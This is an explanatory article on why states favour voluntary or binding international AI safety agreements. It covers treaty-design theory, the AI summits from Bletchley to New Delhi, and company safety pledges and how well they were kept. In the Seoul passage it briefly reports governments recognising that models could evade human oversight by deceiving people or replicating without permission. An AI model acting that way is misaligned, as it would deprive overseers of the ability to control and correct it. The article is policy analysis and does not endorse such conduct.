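# Coalitions of states that favour voluntary commitments in international AI safety agreements

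## Binding, voluntary and consensus-based agreements, and why states prefer one to another

Governments disagree about what kind of international agreement should govern the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some want non-binding pledges that every participant can accept, while others want binding rules and a way to check that states follow them. Diplomats have had much the same argument over nuclear safety, climate, mercury, plastics, weapons, tax, banking and cyber security, and most of the terms used in the AI debate come from scholars who studied those negotiations.

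A binding agreement is a treaty or protocol that creates obligations under international law for the states that join it. A voluntary, or non-binding, commitment is a pledge by states or companies that creates no legal obligation. Lawyers often speak of hard law and soft law instead, though Guzman and Meyer (2010) note in *International Soft Law* that scholars have not agreed on the concept of soft law. A voluntary coalition is the set of states that work for a non-binding outcome in a given negotiation, whether or not they form a named group. On AI, these states do not form a named group, and which states belong varies by forum.

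### Legal force, precision, verification and the decision rule

People arguing about "binding" agreements often conflate four things that negotiators can settle separately: whether the text has legal force, how precisely it describes what parties must do, who checks compliance, and how participants adopt the text.

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) gives a widely used account of how far an agreement resembles law, based on obligation (whether international law binds the parties to it), precision (whether its rules define conduct unambiguously) and delegation (whether third parties have authority to interpret the rules and resolve disputes). Each can vary without the others, so an agreement's legal force does not determine how detailed or demanding its commitments are. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise but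 gives outside bodies almost no authority. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer is also binding, but its substantive commitments are mostly general exhortations. Agenda 21, the development programme that governments adopted at Rio in 1992, has no legal force but goes into great detail on many issues.

Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, instead separates an agreement's form, meaning its legal status and its provisions for monitoring, from its substance, meaning how far parties have to change their policies. Monitoring and substance vary by degree, but a text is either legally binding or not, so a vaguely worded treaty is still law even if it demands little. The 2002 treaty between the United States and Russia on nuclear weapons changed the form of a commitment but not its substance, since by the White House's own description it codified cuts that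 the two presidents had already announced. Raustiala's scheme is probably the more useful one for following negotiations, because states tend to fight first over whether an agreement will be binding and then over its wording. A government that fails to keep an agreement non-binding can still press for vague verbs or for an opt-out clause, which lets a party decline or soften one of the treaty's obligations.

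Verification means that others check whether a party does what it promised. Legally binding agreements do not always include it, since some treaties have inspectors and others have no review procedure. It matters most where the parties distrust each other. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China that would halt work towards AI far beyond human ability, and it makes verification a key part of the treaty for this reason. Authorities would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor what the chips compute.

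Under a consensus rule, participants adopt a text only if no participating state formally objects. During drafting, negotiators put square brackets around words they have not agreed on, and one delegation can keep a bracket in place. Unlike unanimity, consensus does not require anyone to vote yes, but how much difference this makes is contested. At the UN climate talks in Cancún in 2010, the chair, Mexican foreign minister Patricia Espinosa, declared that "the rule of consensus doesn't mean unanimity" and overrode Bolivia, the lone dissenter. Bolivia appealed against her decision, as Wagner (2010) reported in *The rule of consensus doesn't mean unanimity*. *Unanimity or standing aside* (2023) recommends a milder approach for the climate talks, in which the chair invites an unhappy state to "stand aside", neither supporting the text nor stopping it.

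Consensus is more common in practice than in formal rules. *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (Hovi and Sprinz 2006) reproduces counts from a database of international environmental regimes. Unanimity and consensus make up 47% of the decision rules in the formal texts and 79% of those that members actually follow, while qualified majority voting drops from 22% to 8%. Many bodies whose rules allow majority voting seem to use it rarely.

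A blocking state is one whose objection or absence is enough to stop an agreement or make it ineffective. Objection matters mainly under consensus, but absence can matter under any decision rule if the state accounts for enough of the activity in question.

### Three positions

A government can want binding rules, voluntary rules, or no international commitment at all. Governments in the last two groups both resist legal obligations in treaty negotiations. Their behaviour differs only when voluntary agreements are proposed, and some governments reject those too.

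A government's second choice also matters. One that ranks a voluntary text first, a treaty second and no agreement last may threaten to leave the treaty talks, but it would sign if the others stood firm. One that prefers no agreement to a treaty would actually leave. Both have an incentive to sound immovable, so the other delegations have to guess which kind they face.

### The case for voluntary agreements

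Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, describes informal agreements as the most common form of international cooperation and gives several reasons why states choose them. They can be made quickly and quietly, and they avoid the political obstacles of ratification, the domestic approval that makes a treaty binding on a state. Governments can modify them easily or renounce them. The promise is also less visible, so a government stakes less of its reputation on it. States use informal agreements for serious matters too, including the one that ended the Cuban missile crisis.

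Lipson's notes discuss SALT II, a US–Soviet treaty on strategic weapons that the United States never ratified. In May 1982 President Reagan told a press conference that the treaty "simply legitimizes an arms race", but later that month he announced that the United States would not undercut it if the Soviet Union also showed restraint. This commitment did not need a Senate vote, but it had weaknesses typical of informal commitments. Reagan did not make clear which parts of the treaty he would observe, and within a few years each government was accusing the other of violations.

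Ratification is an obstacle to binding agreements. Spilker and Koubi studied 162 countries and 220 environmental treaties between 1950 and 2000, and found that "hard" treaties deter ratification and that countries whose constitutions require a legislative supermajority ratify less often. In the United States, many of the most consequential recent agreements have been wholly or largely non-binding, and domestic law has not traditionally subjected such agreements to the requirements for binding ones (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, 2022). This helps governments that want to act quickly, but it is a drawback for anyone who thinks legislatures should have a say.

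The usual argument for non-binding agreements on AI is that they are quicker to adopt and attract more participants. *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025), from the British research programme K4DD, attributes the wider participation to the lack of a built-in penalty for non-compliance, and argues that such agreements also adapt more easily as the technology changes. Its main example is the recommendation on AI ethics by UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural agency, which applies to all 194 member states. However, a commitment without penalties would attract many states whether or not they intended to act on it.

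The worry about premature lock-in is stronger. A treaty on frontier AI would probably need numerical limits. Scher and colleagues propose prohibiting training runs that use more than 10^24 floating-point operations in total, and they acknowledge that better algorithms and data make models trained at any fixed scale more capable over time. A ceiling that looks cautious when the treaty is signed may be far too loose a few years later, or needlessly tight if safety research goes well.

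Changing the number may then be hard. Hovi and Sprinz point out that where members need unanimity both to introduce a rule and to abolish it, the least enthusiastic state decides whether the rule is adopted and the most enthusiastic state decides whether it is abolished. CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, has a weaker version of this arrangement. It requires two thirds of the votes both to ban trade in a species and to lift the ban, so just over a third can keep a ban in place indefinitely. A government unsure how AI will develop has good reason to consider this before it signs.

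The objection that treaties lock states in, however, applies more to badly drafted treaties than to treaties in general, because negotiators can include ways out. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, explains that under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party cannot withdraw from a treaty that has no provision on withdrawal unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. Negotiators can avoid this default by including a fixed term or a right to leave after giving notice. Finke suggests four months' notice for an AI agreement. That is roughly how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken, and it is shorter than the notice period in about 70% of the 86 agreements in an earlier survey.

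Legal form, monitoring and dispute settlement make a promise more credible by making a violation more damaging to the state that commits it. Guzman stresses in *The Design of International Agreements* that this damage is a net loss to the parties taken together, because the violator loses reputation and nobody else gains what it lost. If violations are likely whatever the parties do, because of accidents or changes of government, they may rationally prefer a weaker form of agreement.

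### The case against

States may comply with weakly enforced treaties because those treaties ask little of them. In the early 1990s a group of scholars found high compliance with treaties that had hardly any enforcement, and concluded that enforcement mattered little. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) accepts the finding but rejects the conclusion. In its analogy, a school board member hears two orchestras make equally few mistakes, although one has cut rehearsals by 75%, and decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestra that rehearses less may have switched to easier music. States likewise choose which treaties to join, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect to violate.

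A study of compliance therefore has to control for depth, meaning how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway. In an illustrative model by Downs and colleagues, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and gain from cutting them together, though each would gain more by cheating. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% is stable if a violation brings two periods of retaliation. As the cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, and even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. Deeper agreements need stronger enforcement, so agreements are likely to be shallow where enforcement is unavailable.

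The evidence from Downs and colleagues fits this reasonably well. SALT II allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. World trade rules became stricter in the 1990s, when the procedure for authorising retaliation also became almost automatic. The arms treaties from the end of the Cold War are harder to explain because they required deep cuts with little enforcement. Downs and colleagues admit that there is no easy answer to these cases, but suggest that the collapse of the Soviet system explains much of the reduction.

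This argument is about treaties, but it is a problem for both sides of the present dispute. High compliance with voluntary pledges on AI would show little unless one knew what the companies and governments would have done without them, and a good record of compliance with treaties does not prove that treaties restrain anyone. Nor does low compliance prove that a rule had no effect. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* treats compliance and effectiveness as separate scales, so a rule can score low on one and high on the other. A state that promises to halve its pollution and cuts it by a third has broken its promise, but it has still done more than a state that kept a promise to change nothing.

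Competition is another argument for binding rules. A state that holds back alone loses ground to its rivals. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused frontier development without China, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only around six months. A voluntary pledge gives a government no assurance that its rivals will hold back too. A treaty without verification may give little more, though. Finke expects that even great powers that had signed a treaty limiting AI would comply mainly to protect their reputations. One view in legal theory, which Raustiala (2008) discusses in *Raustiala on How International Law Works* and partly accepts, is that making an agreement legally binding amounts to writing it on special red paper to signal that the parties are serious. On that view, verification probably matters more than whether the agreement is legally binding.

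The common assumption behind these arguments is that depth trades off against participation, meaning which states join and what share of the regulated activity they hold. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, tested this on more than 200 global environmental treaties. Treaties with more specific obligations had fewer ratifications, as expected. Monitoring and enforcement provisions made no significant difference, and treaties that offered financial or technical assistance, or had procedures for settling disputes, had more members. They conclude that negotiators need not weaken a treaty to attract members. This is hard to reconcile with Spilker and Koubi's result that hard treaties deter ratification, and the two studies conflict on dispute settlement, which Spilker and Koubi count among the deterrents.

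There are two further reasons for caution in applying the study to frontier AI. It covers only treaties that states concluded, so it leaves out negotiations that collapsed over inspections. It also counts every ratification equally, so a small island state's counts as much as China's.

### The least willing state

Arild Underdal, a Norwegian political scientist, gave the best-known account of how consensus shapes a text. His "law of the least ambitious programme", from a 1980 book on fisheries, holds that when an agreement needs the consent of all significant parties and each judges the proposal only on its merits, joint action will go no further than the least enthusiastic party accepts. The law also assumes that states weigh the expected consequences of their options and care only about their own gains. A text that goes beyond what the most reluctant state wants would then leave that state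 worse off than no text at all, so it would block the agreement.

Underdal acknowledged that persuasion, payment or pressure might shift a reluctant party. In 1998 he added that only pivotal states have a real veto. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, for example, came into force even though the United States had repudiated it.

Hovi and Sprinz show that Underdal's law also assumes that each state goes its own way if talks fail. Where a regime already exists, failure usually leaves the existing rules in place, so unanimity protects those rules even if they are the ambitious option. In 1996–97, Britain proposed limiting the powers of the European Court of Justice. It failed because changing the European Union's treaties required unanimity, and Britain could not win over anything close to all the member governments. Frontier AI has so few binding rules to fall back on that Underdal's assumption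 is roughly right in that case.

Determined majorities have also got round reluctant states. In the 1980s Britain was the least ambitious party in European talks on pollution from large power plants. The other governments compensated its former allies until it stood alone, and it then gave way, even though the talks required unanimity. Talks on catalytic converters for small cars stalled under the same rule until the Community moved to majority voting. Moving a negotiation to another body with different members or voting rules is another way to get round reluctant states. Victor's *Toward Effective International Cooperation on Climate Change* (2006) recommends a smaller forum limited to the countries that matter most.

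In a hypothetical negotiation over frontier AI rules, five states, A to E, will accept texts with a strictness of up to 8, 7, 6, 3 and 1 respectively. A, B and C together account for 20% of frontier development, D for 30% and E for 50%. A crude measure of what a text achieves is its strictness multiplied by the share of development it covers.

| Strictness of the text | States that accept it | Share covered | Strictness × share |
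|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D, E | 100% | 1.0 |
| 3 | A, B, C, D | 50% | 1.5 |
| 6 | A, B, C | 20% | 1.2 |

Consensus gives the text of strictness 1, as Underdal's law predicts. The three ambitious states do slightly better by leaving the talks and signing the text they want. They do best with a text of intermediate strictness that D will sign but E will not. Formal models of environmental treaties also find that modest targets can help. Finus and Maus show in *Modesty may pay!* that such targets can raise participation and produce more successful treaties, and Barrett works out in *Consensus Treaties* when a "broad but shallow" treaty beats a "narrow but deep" one.

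The arithmetic is very crude, and different assumptions can easily change the ranking. If every state would have reached strictness 1 without any agreement, that level does not count as depth, and the scores become 0, 1.0 and 1.0. If a third of the development in A to D moves to E to escape the rules, the four-state text scores no better than the text that all five accept. If the others can pay E to accept strictness 2, a text covering all five scores 2.0, more than any of the three.

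The states also do not have to accept the same rule. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, shows that for a broad class of problems the trade-off between membership and depth comes from the assumption that all members set their policies at the same level. If each of the five instead commits to as much as it will accept, the total is at least 2.6. Opt-out clauses are one way to achieve this, although a state may also use them to promise less than it would have accepted.

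The limits can depend on an agreement's legal form. Suppose E would accept strictness 3 in a voluntary text but only 1 in a treaty. If everyone keeps the pledge, the score is 3.0. If E ignores it completely and the others keep it, the score is 1.5, the same as under the four-state treaty. But if the other four comply less once they see E ignoring the pledge, the score falls towards zero, and the treaty without E would have been better. Much of the disagreement about voluntary agreements is about how the willing states behave after an unwilling one has signed and done nothing.

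Finally, multiplying strictness by share assumes that half the coverage gives half the safety. That assumption is tolerable for ordinary pollution. But if the danger comes from whichever developer first builds a sufficiently dangerous system, an agreement that leaves out E, which has half the world's frontier development, may only delay that danger. Scher and colleagues hold this view, which is why they treat the United States and China as indispensable and want the eventual halt to reach every country.

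## The AI safety summits, 2023 to 2026

Governments have negotiated most publicly over frontier AI at four summits, held at Bletchley Park in England, in Seoul, in Paris and in New Delhi. According to TIME, the series began as a place for governments to coordinate action against threats from advanced AI. Every summit ended in declarations without legal force, so no government had to choose between a treaty and a voluntary pledge. Governments disagreed about what the declarations should acknowledge and promise, and two declined to sign the one in Paris.

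The host published a text with a list of the governments that endorsed it. A government that disliked the text could stay off the list but could not veto its publication.

| Declaration | Endorsers | US | UK | China | Threshold or deadline on frontier risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries, EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Seoul leaders, May 2024 | 10 countries, EU | Yes | Yes | No | None |
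| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 27 countries, EU | Yes | Yes | No | Proposals for thresholds planned before the Paris summit |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, EU, African Union Commission | No | No | Yes | None |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries and 2 organisations, later 90 and 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |

### Bletchley and Seoul

In the strongest sentence of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published, the signatories warned that the most capable models had a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The United States, China, India and Britain all endorsed the declaration, and New Zealand joined a year later.

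The signatories resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks, and to develop policies that could differ with national circumstances, so a government could sign without intending to regulate. They assigned the developers of frontier AI a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but gave no test for deciding whether a developer had met it. The text sets no threshold, and the only date it gives is for a planned meeting in 2024.

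A smaller group went further on the summit's second day. *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement that the UK government published, lists ten countries, the EU and ten AI companies, but not China. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection from the think tank Carnegie India, describe the outcome as an agreement on state-led testing of new models before deployment.

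The same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration at Seoul six months later. The *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) contains little on frontier risk beyond the "particular responsibility" of organisations that develop and deploy frontier AI, and a reference to the safety pledges that 16 companies made at the summit.

The next day, ministers from a wider group issued a more specific document, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They recognised that models could pose severe risks by helping non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, or by evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people or replicating without permission. They planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would be severe without adequate safeguards, "with the ambition of developing proposals for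 consideration" before the next summit, in France.

This is the only summit declaration that contains a threshold plan or a deadline on frontier risk. The deadline applied only to proposals, and the ministers described it as an ambition. The British government used firmer language in its press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, which described countries as "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds".

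Chinese officials took part in the safety discussions at Seoul, but China did not sign the ministerial statement. It may have objected to the thresholds. However, Brazil and Ireland, which like China had endorsed the Bletchley text, did not sign at Seoul either, so a missing signature is weak evidence of an objection.

### Paris: the refusal of a non-binding text

France chose a broader subject for the Paris summit. *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), a note from the Council of the European Union, where EU governments meet, lists five topics: AI for the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. It also records that the European Commission had told the Council in November 2024 that any summit statement would be non-binding.

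The final statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published with its list of signatories, does not mention frontier AI. Its strongest sentence on safety is that harnessing the economic and social benefits of AI "depends on advancing Trust and Safety". The only risks the signatories pledged to keep addressing were those to information integrity. They commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but did not mention the threshold proposals that ministers at Seoul had hoped to have ready by then.

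The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. In a statement quoted by Singh and colleagues, the British government objected that the text "did not provide clarity on global governance" and did not go far enough on AI and national security. Singh and colleagues base their account of the American position on Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit. Vance wanted the discussion to shift towards the opportunities of AI and warned that excessive European regulation could impede innovation.

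The British government complained that the Paris statement did too little, while the Americans worried about too much regulation. The statement created no legal obligations, so neither government could have been avoiding one. American officials may have disliked its support for a UN dialogue on AI governance, or its references to human rights, gender equality and market concentration. In the terms set out earlier, the United States acted in Paris as a government that rejects even voluntary international commitments, though it may have objected only to this one.

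Britain's explanation for refusing to sign the Paris declaration is hard to reconcile with its decision a year later to sign a New Delhi text that contains nothing on global governance or national security. The New Delhi text does have a short passage on secure AI, and Britain had come to prefer the word "security", renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit. But if Britain really refused in Paris because the text lacked clarity and ambition, it should have refused in New Delhi too. Britain may have wanted to match Washington's position. The two governments have taken the same side on all the summit declarations, though there are too few of these for this to be strong evidence.

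### New Delhi: 86 countries and two organisations

India was the first developing country to host the summit, and it wanted to discuss the use of AI in farming, health care, education and public services. When the declaration came out on 21 February 2026, 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed it (Daily Sabah, *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps*, 2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within three days (IANS, *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, 2026). India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) now lists 90 countries as endorsers, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain, along with the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

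The Indian government delayed the summit's final statement by a day to collect more signatures. The day before publication, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that more than 70 had signed and that "we are just trying to maximize the number", as Arab News reported in *Global AI summit in India still without final statement*.

The words "safety", "risk" and "frontier" do not appear in the declaration. The nearest it comes to a sentence on danger is that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". There is no duty, threshold or deadline. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times, mostly attached to a list of initiatives:

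- a charter on access to AI resources
- a collection of successful AI uses for other countries to copy
- a network of institutions that use AI in science
- a shared set of tools and benchmarks for trustworthy AI, called the Trusted AI Commons
- principles on retraining workers and on energy-efficient AI

Governments did not commit themselves even to these initiatives. For most of them, the signatories only "take note", a phrase diplomats use to acknowledge something without endorsing it. The charter had its own list of supporters, which Singh and colleagues put at 25 countries and organisations. The EU endorsed the declaration but reportedly withheld support for some deliverables that it thought duplicated UN mechanisms, according to *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) by the consultancy DGA Group.

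The United States could sign the declaration partly because the text contains no governance measures. On 20 February the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI" (Free Malaysia Today, 2026), and the next day the United States was listed as a signatory. The declaration omits the Paris statement's references to the UN, human rights, gender equality and market concentration. It refers instead to respect for "national sovereignty", to "industry-led voluntary measures" and to policy that enables innovation.

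At the summit, India and the United States also signed a bilateral declaration promising an approach to AI that is "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", and India joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the supply chains for AI. These agreements may have done as much as the drafting of the summit's declaration to persuade the United States to sign it, but there is no direct evidence either way.

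China probably needed less persuading, since it had already endorsed the Bletchley and Paris texts. DGA Group points out that the New Delhi declaration also describes open-source AI favourably, and that Chinese laboratories dominate this field. But few Chinese delegates attended, so China's signature is weak evidence of how engaged it was.

The declaration's text was almost settled by 10 February 2026, when the Council of the European Union circulated a revised version to its telecommunications working party (*AI Impact Summit Declaration*, 2026). Three days later the Council sent delegations a copy for endorsement (*Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union*, 2026). Both versions match the final text almost word for word, including the "voluntary" labels, so any concessions India made to win signatures came before the summit.

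In December 2025 the Indian government announced a preparatory meeting to explore an "AI Safety Commons" for developing countries, according to the Press Information Bureau's *IIT Madras and IndiaAI Mission to Host Global Conclave* (2025). By 10 February 2026 this had become the Trusted AI Commons. The working group responsible was called "Safe and Trusted AI", but the matching heading in the summit declaration is "Secure and Trusted AI".

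Accounts of why this happened differ. DGA Group thinks some provisions were softened under external pressure, but does not name the governments that applied it. It adds that "inclusivity", a central theme of Prime Minister Modi's address, is missing from the text. Singh and colleagues write that India chose not to push for safety in the declaration. They may be inclined to see the outcome as India's own choice because Carnegie India was a partner in one of the summit's working groups. The Indian government had shown interest in a safety commons two months earlier, which fits the account of outside pressure somewhat better.

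### Did weaker content buy wider endorsement?

Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group, called the New Delhi declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises" and took the American signature as a sign of the kind of agenda it served. The raw figures seem to support the idea that India traded content for signatures. Singh and colleagues count 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley text, 14 in the Seoul leaders' declaration, 6 in the Paris statement and none in the New Delhi declaration. The number of signatory countries went from 28 to 10, then 58, then 90.

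Most of that growth, though, comes from the size of the meetings. The Bletchley endorsers were the countries represented there, whereas over 100 countries sent participants to Paris and to New Delhi. The fair comparison is therefore between Paris, where 58 countries endorsed, and New Delhi, where 90 did. Of the Paris signatories, 51 are also on the New Delhi list and seven, including Nigeria and South Africa, are not. The other 39 countries on the New Delhi list had not signed in Paris.

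Few of those 39 do any significant frontier development. Several, such as Bhutan, Nepal and Sri Lanka, are India's neighbours and probably signed more because of Indian diplomacy than because of any change of wording. The United States is the most important gain by share of frontier development, so the main question is whether weaker content persuaded it to sign. Britain seems to have followed the United States, or at least signed alongside it.

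The summits' shift away from frontier risk was mostly not a concession to the United States. Under President Biden, the United States signed the two strongest texts, which covered catastrophic harm and thresholds. It later refused to sign the Paris statement, which no longer covered frontier risk. The European Commission was already showing drafts of that statement to EU governments on 14 January 2025, six days before President Trump took office, so the broader theme was not a concession to his administration. The host's choice of subject better explains the change.

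Governments were also losing interest in safety for reasons unrelated to any declaration. In June 2025 the United States turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in November the European Commission proposed changes to the EU's AI Act that it presented partly as a way to promote innovation. At New Delhi companies announced over $200 billion of investment, and thirteen AI developers made pledges on publishing usage data and testing models in more languages. Fortune (2026) described the week as big on investment and "thinner on binding commitments". An Indian summit would probably have produced a declaration about development even if every government had been willing to sign something stronger.

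The change of administration altered what the United States would accept. In 2023 it signed a British text that mentioned catastrophic harm. By 2026, a host that wanted its signature had good reason to leave out anything resembling international governance, and perhaps the word "safety" too. The best evidence that India gave up content in exchange for endorsement is that the Safety Commons was replaced and references to the UN and human rights were missing. This evidence is circumstantial, because no American official is on record demanding any of these changes.

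Comparing agreements from the same summit holds the host and the American administration constant, but the results are mixed. At Bletchley, the smaller group made a more specific agreement, on testing, than the 28 countries did. At Seoul, the 27 countries agreed to work on thresholds, while the ten leaders signed a more general text. So a larger group does not always produce a weaker document, at least when nothing in it is binding.

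India's case also shows how a host can recreate the effect of a consensus rule without having one. India could have published its statement without the United States, as France did, but it chose to seek as many signatories as possible. It therefore had to take account of the least enthusiastic important government, much as Underdal's law predicts for talks that need everyone's consent.

India gave up very little depth, since none of the earlier texts required any government to change its behaviour. But the Seoul ministers had at least set a date and a task that critics could hold them to, whereas the New Delhi text contains nothing that a government could be accused of failing to do.

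### The 2027 summit in Geneva

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva, as its president, Guy Parmelin, announced in New Delhi, and the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028 (Swissinfo, *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The Geneva summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027, back to back with AI for Good, an annual event of the UN's telecommunications agency. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) lists two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity for all, and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". Switzerland also wants to establish stable processes for international dialogue on AI governance.

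The word "safe" is therefore back, and the motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", but the published priorities include neither a treaty nor a return to the Seoul thresholds. Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the particle physics laboratory CERN until 2025, leads the preparations as the Swiss delegate. The Swiss government expects to spend about CHF 6 million and says sponsors will not have undue influence, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*.

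Singh and colleagues think the leading AI powers have little interest in a watchdog like the International Atomic Energy Agency. They suggest that Switzerland could instead start talks on an institution modelled on CERN, which would independently audit AI models for countries that cannot afford to do so themselves. The White House opposes any international mandate to govern AI, which is an obstacle to anything more formal. Some of the people most concerned about frontier risk are already turning to other forums. DGA Group expects much of the work on global AI governance to move to safety-focused organisations and to conferences in Singapore and Shanghai, with Chinese but not American delegations attending.

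## What AI companies' voluntary safety commitments have delivered

Governments that resist binding rules on frontier AI often propose that companies promise to regulate themselves instead. President Trump obtained such a promise from six American companies on 29 September 2026. Sanger (2026) reported that David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, called it far better than waiting years for an international agreement that would probably never happen. Companies have made similar pledges since 2023, so there is some evidence of how well they work, though it is limited.

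### The four pledges

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined a year later. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, set out what they promised:

- to have insiders and outsiders probe models for dangerous behaviour (red-teaming)
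- to share information about risks with governments and one another
- to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run the model
- to reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities
- to help people recognise AI-generated audio and images
- to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do
- to research risks to society
- to apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer

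The companies meant to keep these commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

The G7 governments published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, as part of their Hiroshima process. It has 11 commitments, on matters such as risk management and data protection, but companies did not sign it as they did the White House pledges. In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, added a voluntary reporting framework. Participating companies answer a questionnaire about how they follow the code, and the OECD publishes their answers.

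The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, were more demanding. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, although each company chose its own. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

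The September 2026 "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Trump calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, describes "four layers of controls and audits": internal controls on what models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it, and all but xAI had also signed the 2023 pledges.

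| Pledge | Companies | Deadline | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | 16 by July 2024 | None | Nobody |
| Hiroshima code, 2023 | No list of signatories | None | Companies report on themselves through the OECD |
| Seoul, 2024 | 16 at the summit | Frameworks due by the Paris summit | Anyone can see whether a framework exists |
| Joint Commitment, 2026 | 6 | None | An auditor that each company finds for itself |

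### How the companies scored on the 2023 pledges

Wang and colleagues did the most thorough study of compliance with any of these pledges. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and scored all 16 companies on them. A company earned a point only if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

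The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple scored lowest at 13%. Every company reported on its models' capabilities, which also helps to market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the US government, through agreements that gave its AI Safety Institute direct access to their models. They were also the only two that had red-teamed for all the risks listed in the pledge.

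The average is probably a little too high. Companies scored highest, 92%, on the commitment to label audio and images, but half of them earned the points without making models that produce either. Without the four indicators for that commitment, the average falls to about 47%.

Companies scored worst on securing model weights, which arguably matters most for frontier risk because no other safeguard applies to a stolen model. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. The lower figure must be correct, because with eleven companies at zero and none earning full marks on the three indicators, the average cannot exceed 21%.

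A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of action, so a company may have acted without publishing anything. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reason to keep quiet about how it guards its weights. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that for each security indicator, at least one company published enough to meet it, so some disclosure must be possible. Vague wording also makes some scores too high. Meta earned the point for protecting children by partnering with a child-safety organisation, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

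### Would the companies have done it anyway?

The scores do not show whether the companies would have acted the same way without signing, a question Downs and colleagues raised about treaties. Wang and colleagues did not score the companies before they signed, and there is no comparison group of similar companies that did not sign.

The limited evidence suggests that much of the compliance would have happened anyway. The seven companies that signed first scored 69% on average, against 45% for the eight that signed in September 2023. Both groups had more than 15 months to comply before the scoring, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier safety, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Membership may help companies comply,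 but the members also have the largest safety teams and the most to publish.

Before the Seoul summit opened, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks of roughly the kind its pledge required, so the pledge cannot explain why those three frameworks exist. It may have mattered more for companies that had none, and it made a missing framework easy to notice.

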